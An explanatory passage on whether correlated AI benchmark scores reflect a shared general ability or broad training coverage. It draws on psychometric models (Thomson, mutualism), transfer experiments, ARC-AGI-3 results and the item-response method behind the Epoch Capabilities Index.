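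Frequency can't be the only thing that determines the order in which a network learns skills, because some skills are useful for building others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) estimates the time to learn a skill as its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often examples require it. A network that has to calculate *x*⁸ may do better to learn squaring first and apply it three times, even if every example requires *x*⁸.

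This gives a possible reason for the power law that Michaud and colleagues assume. Suppose each level of specialisation has ten times as many skills as the one before, and each of those skills matters a hundredth as often. Frequency then falls as the square of a skill's rank, which is again the case *α* = 1. Minniti and colleagues still have to assume that the relation between these two rates stays the same at every level.

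### Sudden gains beneath a smooth average

Minniti and colleagues also measured how much averaging smooths a curve. They trained a network on 64 tasks like Michaud's. The loss on each task fell sharply at a different time, and the fall in the weighted average was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on a single task. When a task combined two skills, its loss could drop in two steps with a pause between them.

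Researchers know which skills such experiments involve because they designed them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for skills without specifying them in advance. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the digits of its answers by how their losses changed over time. This separated the hundreds digits from the tens digits but didn't isolate the digits that involved carrying a one. The researchers then divided each change in loss according to the directions in which training had moved the parameters, and grouped the digits by these partial losses. In the best resulting group, 97% of the digits involved a carry, compared with at most 52% when they used the undivided losses.

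In a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, the same method found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as a descriptive phrase set off by commas. Some of the partial losses changed suddenly while the total loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

The groups are better evidence of separate skills than the apparent breakthroughs are. The study counts the sharpest bend in a curve as a breakthrough, however slight the bend, so even a gradual curve has one. By this measure, 36% of the groups in the addition model had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off. Both language models in the study were also tiny by current standards.

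### Correlated scores without a shared skill

Learning skills in a fixed order would make scores on unrelated tests correlate too. Suppose one test uses only the odd-numbered skills in Michaud's sequence and another uses only the even-numbered ones. A model that has learned the first 100 skills has 50 for each test, and a model that has learned the first 1,000 has 500 for each. The two scores would rise together almost perfectly across models, though the tests share no skills, because the models differ only in how many skills they have learned. That number depends on their size and training data.

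Correlations can also arise among test-takers who acquire their abilities in no particular order. Spearman had argued that a general ability must cause the correlations between mental tests when they follow the one-factor pattern, in which each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same pattern with dice.

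If you throw twenty dice and add them up, then rethrow ten of them and add up all twenty again, the two totals will correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because they share half their dice. If the totals contain different numbers of dice, the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each total. For two of Thomson's imaginary tests, which have 20 and 21 dice and share 5, the correlation is 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

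Thomson arranged 145 such elements into ten tests so that no element entered more than five of them. The correlations between the tests differed by only 0.016 on average from those a single factor would produce, and telling the two apart would have taken more than a thousand test-takers. Thomson and some students then threw 145 dice, one for each element, 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys. The results passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor.

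Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand, and Spearman objected to this. The later version of the theory, which Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, dates to 1950–51, leaves them to chance. If two tests draw on random shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *N* independent elements, they should have about *p*₁*p*₂*N* elements in common, and their correlation is

$$r = \frac{p_1 p_2 N}{\sqrt{p_1 N \cdot p_2 N}} = \sqrt{p_1}\,\sqrt{p_2}$$

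This is the pattern a single factor would produce, with loadings of √*p*₁ and √*p*₂. If each test draws on a random half of the elements, any two tests correlate at about 0.5. For ten tests, the first component then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of the variance, which is typical of human test results. Yet only about one element in a thousand is used in all ten tests.

Tredoux defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson had only divided general ability into pieces. Since any element can contribute to any test, Tredoux argues, the elements together form a pool that is general intelligence under another name. This objection has some merit. With ten tests that each use half the elements, a person's average score would correlate at about 0.95 with the sum of all their elements, so the general factor would measure a real total. Zhu found that the first component of 12 AI benchmarks explained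 79% of the variance. To match that figure, each benchmark would have to draw on more than three-quarters of all the elements, which is close to a general ability.

However, a total is different from a cause, because strengthening one of Thomson's elements raises scores only on the tests that use it, not on every test as strengthening a general ability would.

### Abilities that help one another grow

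A third explanation needs neither a general ability nor overlapping tests. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues turned this idea into the mutualism model, adapting equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the growth of ability *i* as

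$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

The first part is ordinary S-shaped growth at rate *a*ᵢ towards a limit *K*ᵢ. The second part is the help from the other abilities, with *M*ᵢⱼ setting how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

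So a person's final level in each ability is their own limit for it plus a contribution from every other ability. The limits are uncorrelated, which means that someone with a high limit for vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for arithmetic. The final levels correlate all the same. With ten abilities, and each adding just 0.075 of its level to each of the others, every pair ends up correlating at 0.50. A score table alone therefore can't distinguish this from Thomson's model or from a single general ability:

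| Mechanism | Setting for ten tests | Correlation of each pair | Effect of improving one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Loading of 0.71 on every test | 0.50 | All ten scores rise |
| Overlapping elements | Each test uses a random half | 0.50 | About half the scores rise slightly |
| Mutualism | Each ability adds 0.075 of its level to each other one | 0.50 | One score rises, and the other nine rise about a fifth as much |

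The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected to the model, arguing that correlations produced by skills helping each other should strengthen throughout childhood, whereas the general factor is already stable at age three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his argument. If skills help each other in AI models too, correlations between tests should be weak early in training and grow stronger later. Researchers could test this with checkpoints from many differently trained models.

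### A statistical factor and a causal ability

Van der Maas and colleagues compare two interpretations of a factor, as a cause of the measurements or as a summary of them. Factor analysis of readings from several poor thermometers in many places will find one factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but it doesn't cause them. Companies' fortunes determine the index, so a mistake in calculating it would not make any company poorer. A general factor could be either a cause or a summary.

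Correlations between test scores cannot settle whether the scores come from a single factor or many independent elements, because Thomson's model, which uses many elements, can match a factor model's correlations as closely as anyone likes. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of research notes, suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. Suppose each person's scores on three tests are plotted as a point in three dimensions. With a single factor, everyone's expected scores lie on one straight line, and only noise moves the observed scores off it. With many independent elements, the expected scores can lie anywhere. This check is easier for AI models than for people, because researchers can run a model on the same test hundreds of times to average out the noise. But scattered points would not refute Spearman's theory, because it also gave each test a specific ability of its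 own, which would move people off the line too.

Eysenck (1987) pointed out that if Thomson's theory is right, a test's loading on the general factor should depend on how many elements the test uses, so very narrow tests should have low loadings. Critics report that some narrow tests load highly, and that brain damage can impair one ability and spare the others. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure how robust these findings are. Researchers could in principle test the prediction in AI models by counting the internal components that a benchmark relies on and comparing the count with the benchmark's loading.

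These models show that separate skills could produce the curves and correlations, not that they do, so they aren't evidence that AI lacks a general ability. Thomson warned readers against concluding that general ability is a fiction, and thought the mathematics left the question entirely open. More than one of the explanations could also be true at once. An AI model might have a few broadly useful abilities and many narrow skills, all of which help one another develop during training.

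### Looking for a common cause inside models

The case for a common cause is stronger for language models than Thomson's argument alone suggests, because so much is known about the models. Nearly all of them are transformers that learned to predict tokens from overlapping text. Krakauer proposes that the general factor is closer to a real mechanism if the models' scores rise together because of their shared design and training objective, and closer to a statistical summary if the cause is shared text or merely that later models are better.

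A feature that all the models share cannot by itself explain why some score higher than others. The cause of the general factor has to be something that varies between models, such as their size, and affects many abilities at once. The shared design might explain why extra size helps with both law and coding, but extra size would also help with both if it just made room for more unrelated skills.

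To look for a mechanism, Krakauer removed the first component and checked whether the same benchmarks still grouped together in a later set of models. The remaining correlations kept the same sign for four of the six pairs of benchmarks, but all four were negative, and removing the first component tends to make the remaining correlations negative anyway. In a set of five benchmarks, the remaining correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer calls the result mixed, and there are too few models to support a much firmer conclusion.

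Unlike correlational studies, experiments let researchers change one part of a model and leave the rest alone. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks with known solutions, such as adding binary numbers. They found that a model could represent useful intermediate results, such as the carried digit, well before its loss improved. When they erased the carry from the internal state of a model that could add 16-bit numbers almost perfectly, its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03. Erasing a random direction instead made almost no difference.

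Erasing a second feature, the next digit of the first number, had no effect on the 16-bit model but badly damaged a 32-bit one. The 16-bit model evidently contained that information without depending on it in that form. So finding a component in a model does not show that it contributes to the model's score.

Each of these networks performed only one task, so the results can't show whether any component supports abilities in general. To test that, researchers would have to alter one component of a broadly capable model and measure the effect on many unrelated tasks. If the change made the model worse at every task, the result would be ambiguous. Cutting a computer's power also stops every program, but that doesn't explain why some programs are better than others. Improvement on many tasks would be more informative. If strengthening one component raised scores in law, coding and mathematics,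 and models with higher scores on all tasks had a stronger version of it, that component would be a plausible cause of the general factor.

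## Whether progress comes from general ability or from training on more tasks

Another way to look for a common cause is to study how developers raise scores and how models do on tasks they never trained on. Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers do all of that work at once. These are the purest forms of the shared-ability account and the coverage account, respectively.

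The history of AI has examples of progress from both general ability and training on specific tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned from loosely selected web text and beat specialised programs at many language tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In the deep world, a training method invented for programming would probably help with law and biology too. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every point on every benchmark, so Burnham expects progress to stay broad only as long as investment keeps growing.

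### How a shared budget makes unrelated skills correlate

A very simple model shows why a table of scores looks much the same in both worlds. Suppose a model's level in skill *i* is the developer's general budget *b* plus an independent amount *e*ᵢ that reflects luck and local effort:

$$s_i = b + e_i, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(s_i, s_j) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

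If the budget has a variance of 4 across developers and each independent part has a variance of 1, every pair of skills correlates at 4/5 = 0.8. With 12 tests, the first component would account for 82% of the variation, close to the 79% that Zhu found for 12 real benchmarks, even though improving one skill does not improve any other. As in Thomson's model, a general factor appears without a general ability, but here its cause is outside the AI models, in their developers' budgets.

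The two worlds differ in how scores correlate among models that cost the same. In the contingent world, the correlation in this example falls to zero. It would turn negative if spending more on coding meant spending less on vision, and the component on which Claude models score high is slight evidence of such a trade-off. In the deep world, some developers would still use their money better than others, and their models would be better at all tasks. Kearns found that scores still correlated at 0.48 on average after an adjustment for model size. This counts somewhat against a purely contingent world, but developers also spend their budgets on things other than size.

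### The coverage argument

The case for the coverage account rests on three premises:

1. Developers train models on more and more kinds of task.
2. Training on one kind of task helps little with other kinds.
3. Benchmarks mostly contain the kinds of task that developers train on.

If all three are true, a rising index mostly reflects how many kinds of task the training covered. This conclusion depends on each of them. If training on one kind of task helped a lot with others, adding new tasks would increase a shared ability as well as coverage. If benchmarks contained mostly unfamiliar tasks, coverage could not explain the rising scores.

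### Spending on training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks that come with a way to check the result. A typical one is faulty software with tests that the repaired version has to pass. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that a leading company could reasonably spend about $1 billion on environments, assuming it devotes a twentieth of its total spending to them. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. These prices are plausible because the compute to train on one hard programming task costs perhaps $10 to $1,000, and it can make sense to spend a similar amount on the task itself.

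That calculation estimates what environments are worth to a company, not what anyone paid for them. Still, Redwood Research thinks better environments drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. It doubts that they will push progress above the existing trend, because the trend already includes their effect. On this view, the straight line on a capability chart is the sum of many advances that took hard work and looked like breakthroughs to the people working on them. So we would expect a capability index to rise smoothly if developers were paying to train one ability after another.

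According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), current reasoning models can automate a domain if the underlying model already knows enough about it and a program can check the answers exactly. Both conditions are expensive to meet, so the paper predicts that companies will meet them first in the most profitable domains.

Better data may also account for much of what analysts credit to better algorithms. When a new model gets higher scores from the same compute, outsiders usually attribute this to algorithmic progress, whatever the developer changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data can lower the loss on correct answers far more than changing the model's design does. But data can improve without covering more kinds of task. Clear explanations of physics, for example, might make a model better at reasoning in general, which would support the shared-ability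 account.

There is good reason to believe that developers train models on more kinds of task each year, but there is very little public information about how many, because companies don't publish lists of them.

### How far training in one domain helps in others

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model in one domain and measuring it in another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They gave separate copies reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, then tested every copy in all four domains. The gains, in percentage points, were as follows:

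| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Almost any training improved the model's mathematics. On average, training in another domain produced 82% of the gain in mathematics that came from training on mathematics itself. The equivalent figure was 12% for puzzles and 11% for logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and little of the other material, so reinforcement learning of any kind brought out mathematical ability it already had. If they are right, even the transfer to mathematics depended on the model having trained on mathematics earlier.

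Some of the transfer may come from the model learning to give answers the scorer can read, rather than from better reasoning. The science test was GPQA, whose questions normally have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The untrained model scored between 8% and 11%, probably because the scorer could not read many of its answers. Any training that rewards a properly finished answer would help with that. After training on mathematics, the model scored 9 points higher in science, but its score of 19.6% was still below the guessing rate.

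Training in one domain can also lower a model's score in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score was 12.9 points lower than after science alone. Mixing the domains avoided most of this loss, and training on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic gave a higher logic score (95%) than training on logic alone (88%).

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found a similar problem in agents, which are models that take a series of actions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the others. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the other environments fell as scores in the training environment rose.

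Liu and colleagues found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared models for SciWorld better than training on ALFWorld did. ALFWorld is more like SciWorld, since one involves handling objects in a house and the other involves handling them in a laboratory. If models mainly learned kinds of task, as the coverage account holds, ALFWorld should have been the better preparation. Liu and colleagues put the result down to how much information the agent has to take in during training and how much planning it has to do. When they added irrelevant details to an environment's descriptions, without changing the task, the agents did better in other environments. This suggests that the models were learning something more general than how to push boxes, such as how to pick out relevant details and plan ahead.

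The clearest case of broad transfer comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). Here the model's job was to predict how a computer system would respond to an agent's action, for example what a terminal would print after a command. The researchers used only terminal data in the reinforcement learning stage, and all four scores rose:

| Test domain | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
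| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to outside tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers conclude that the model learned how environments work in general, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. They may be right, but the model could instead have been learning what the task was, since it had no earlier training in this sort of prediction and the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps. All four domains also involve the same task, so they differ less than mathematics and puzzles do.

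The training method matters as well. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models that were strong at mathematics and found that their gains carried over to other domains in some models but not in others. According to Liu and colleagues, it also found that reinforcement learning preserved abilities in other domains better than training on worked examples did.

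The premise that training on one kind of task helps little with others is therefore too strong. In these experiments, the effect on other tasks ranged from nearly the full benefit of training to a loss in performance. The experiments were also small, using models with 4 to 35 billion parameters trained on narrow sets of problems. Transfer could well be greater in a leading model trained on thousands of kinds of task.

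### Benchmarks designed to be unfamiliar

The ARC-AGI series is the longest-running attempt to test models on tasks they have not trained on. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. Chollet noted, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation.

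The o3 system had trained on the public puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, now thinks that training on many similar puzzles gave later models a shortcut. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. A puzzle with a new rule is then likely to resemble ones the model has already seen. The foundation's evidence is a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt represented colours as numbers without explaining the code or naming the benchmark, but the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC-AGI. The foundation cannot tell whether developers covered these puzzles deliberately. Researchers had built the benchmark to resist training, but its first two versions still ended up inside the training distribution.

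They designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make that harder. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones use largely different mechanics. A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2$$

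A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The testers stop the run beyond about that point.

Leading models went from nothing to full marks in eight months. The best score at release was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports either 62.7% or 99.9% for OpenAI's September model, depending on the test conditions. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. The same page shows how differently models with similar scores on the older puzzles can do on the games:

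| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the grid puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. The coverage account easily explains this, since both models trained on plenty of grid puzzles and only one could handle other tasks. But the scoring rule also squares the ratio and stops slow runs, which turns a moderate difference in efficiency into a very large difference in score.

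Part of the rise also came from changes in how ARC Prize ran the tests. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the standard one for ARC-AGI-3 discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that keeping the reasoning, and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. The ban is sensible because a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another.

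The harness cannot explain the whole difference in scores, because under the same standard conditions GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% two months later. Either Astra had become much better at working out unfamiliar games, or OpenAI had trained it on many similar ones. The foundation tries to discount gains from such training, but outsiders cannot know how much of it happened. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so training on imitations should help less than it did with the grid puzzles. On balance, the result is the best evidence so far that scores can rise on tasks outside the training distribution. ARC Prize calls it meaningful progress towards generalisation, though it points out that the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most real work.

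If one ability governed everything, such a leap should have shown up elsewhere too. The evidence is mixed. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's index put Astra clearly ahead of every other model, while Artificial Analysis's index gave it the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### New problems and new domains

A problem can be new to a model because it is an unseen example of a familiar kind, or because it belongs to a kind the model has never practised. Liu and colleagues compare moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay with moving from shopping to mathematics. Most of the striking results of 2026 are on new problems in domains where models have been trained heavily.

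In theoretical physics, for example, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49. Without web access, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46. In several cases Astra's answer looked wrong at first, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions.

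The answers to these problems could not be looked up, but the methods had been published. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to extend an existing result. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed a parameter. One problem, for instance, needed a four-dimensional version of a black-hole calculation that a paper had done in five dimensions. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted them. Results with and without web access differed little, which suggests to the researchers that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

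The results show that agents generalise very well from one calculation to a closely related one, better than a crude version of the coverage account would predict. They provide little evidence about work that has no established method. The researchers' impression, which they could not quantify, is that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when stuck. They also note that agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves.

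Open mathematical problems are a harder test because no existing method had solved them. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's proof, released in September 2026, shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. No proof existed before, so the model can't have memorised one. But mathematics is also one of the domains that developers have trained on most heavily, and a program can check a formal proof exactly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) suspects that recent models still do best where answers are easy to verify, and says the key unknown is how robust Astra's new abilities are.

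GPT-5.6 Sol shows the gap between the two kinds of novelty. It solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and at about the same time scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Even with the better settings, it scored 38% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. A person who could settle a famous conjecture would be unlikely to struggle with simple puzzle games. But the model also completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, though the game is a sequel to one that people have written about at length.

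How much this evidence weakens the coverage account depends on what counts as a kind of task. If "research mathematics" is a single kind, the account survives, but its supporters have to accept that training on some of mathematics lets a model make discoveries in the rest. If each mathematical topic is a separate kind, there has clearly been a lot of transfer between kinds, so the premise that transfer is small is false. Supporters rarely say how broad a kind is, which makes the claim difficult to test.

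### Skill and the ability to acquire skill

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how many tasks it can do. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a thousand games and the other from a hundred million. By this standard, the first is far more intelligent. A developer with enough data and compute can train a system to a high level of skill at almost any fixed task, so a high score is weaker evidence of intelligence the more training went into it. *ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

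Astra has passed the human level by the benchmark's own measure, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But that measure counts only actions within a game. It excludes the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model, as well as its reasoning between moves. Running Astra on the private games cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so it isn't obvious how much of either player's prior learning a fair comparison should include.

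Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes learning from competence. A translation program can be highly competent without learning anything further, and a system can be good at learning before it is competent at anything else. He treats the ability to learn as a capability in itself, and general intelligence as the general development of capabilities. A large collection of AI services would therefore be generally intelligent if one of them developed new services, even if no single program was good at everything.

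Even if the coverage account is right and each model can do only what its training covered, the company that builds the models can keep acquiring skills. It notices what its models can't do, builds training tasks for the missing skill and adds them to the next model's training. The company is a slow and expensive learner by Chollet's standard, but it still counts as a general learner by Drexler's. AI models can already help write the training tasks, and as they take over more of that work, the distinction between a model and the process that improves it will become less clear.

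Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and argue that evaluation has no need of an underlying ability. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[\,f_M(t)\,]$$

Here *f*ᴍ(*t*) is model *M*'s performance on task *t*, and *Q* is the probability distribution over tasks. This defines breadth clearly, without assuming that success at different tasks has the same cause. Its weakness is that someone has to choose *Q*. Two models with the same average over today's tasks may perform very differently when the tasks change.

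### When coverage becomes generality

An essay called *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* compares a system that has 1,000 skills and no transfer between them with one that has 100 skills, each of which extends to slightly unfamiliar domains. Which is better depends on whether the extensions can form a chain, with each new skill helping the system to reach the next. A little arithmetic makes this more precise. If every skill lets a system pick up *r* further skills without special training, and each of those lets it pick up *r* more, then *n* trained skills grow into

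$$n\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

as long as *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.5, the 100 skills become 200. They become 1,000 only when *r* reaches 0.9. At *r* = 1 or above, the number grows without limit and the developer can stop adding tasks.

The contingent world corresponds to an *r* of zero. As *r* rises towards 1, less of what the system can do comes from direct training, and at some point it makes more sense to talk about a general ability. The two accounts are then the ends of a range, and the question is where current models lie on it and which way they are moving.

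This is also the best reply to the coverage argument, because developers can train a model to explore an unfamiliar system, plan, learn from a few examples and notice its own mistakes. A model that can do these things can handle tasks that nobody trained it on. Training that covers learning new tasks therefore produces general ability, and the coverage argument would explain how that shared ability arose instead of offering an alternative to it. The finding that Sokoban is good preparation for laboratory tasks is consistent with this.

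The reply succeeds as a point about where broad training could lead. It doesn't settle how much of the rise in any index so far came from skills like these and how much from direct practice on the kinds of task in the benchmarks. Different observations would help to separate the two:

| Observation | If coverage explains most of the rise | If a shared ability explains most of it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps one kind of task out of training while adding many others | The score on that kind hardly changes | The score rises with the rest |
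| Researchers compare models with equal training budgets | Scores on different tests are unrelated or trade off | Scores still rise and fall together |
| Successive models learn the same new kind of task | Each needs about as many examples as the last | Later models need far fewer |
| Spending on new training tasks stops, while training compute still grows | The index soon flattens | The index keeps rising |

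Burnham suggests that outsiders could run a version of the held-out test by finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Burnham also suspects a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the leading models do badly attract more attention.

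A developer could test this more cleanly by removing every environment and document of one kind, such as bookkeeping, from the training of several successive models and measuring how well each one did bookkeeping. This would be hard because pretraining uses web text, which contains traces of almost every human activity. A newly invented activity with its own rules would avoid that problem for as long as the developer kept it out of training.

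## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the size of a capability gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to measure the size of the step from one model to the next, whether the gain comes from wider training or a stronger shared ability. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare pupils who took different exams.

### Comparing models that took different tests

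Epoch AI uses item response theory, a family of formulas that estimate the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the approach behind the index. Item response theory normally works with answers to individual questions. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were one large question. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

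$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic curve, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The link function is the curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score.

A small invented example shows how the formula connects models that have no test in common. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1:

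| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken |
| Q | 88% | 27% |
| R | not taken | 73% |

On the logistic curve, a score of 50% means the model is level with the test, 73% means it is 1 unit above, 88% means 2 units above, and 27% means 1 unit below. Q is therefore 2 units ahead of P. The hard test is 1 unit above Q, and R is 1 unit above the hard test, so R is 2 units ahead of Q and 4 ahead of P. P and R can be compared only through Q. If the slopes are unknown, at least two models have to take both tests, because the only way to tell whether one test separates models more sharply than the other is to compare the gap between the same two models on each.

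The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in capability, but only over a narrow range. Mixing easy and hard questions widens that range but makes similar models harder to tell apart.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles have a slope of 0.21. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% as *α*(*C* − *D*) goes from −1.39 to 1.39, an increase of 2.77. Dividing 2.77 by the slope gives a capability gain of about 35 ECI points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. A jump from 20% to 80% therefore indicates a much smaller gain in capability on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

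### Fitting the index

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs without a score. They used these scores to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Two of these values were fixed by convention, leaving 253 to estimate. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

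The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the range of values for each number that could plausibly have produced the scores, rather than a single best value. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval around it. The calculation does not use release dates, companies or training compute, so it does not force newer models to rank higher.

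Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0% and the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For example, in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers had errors, so a perfect model could score only 57%. Rescaling turns a raw score of 40% into 70%, which moves a model from below the benchmark's difficulty to above it.

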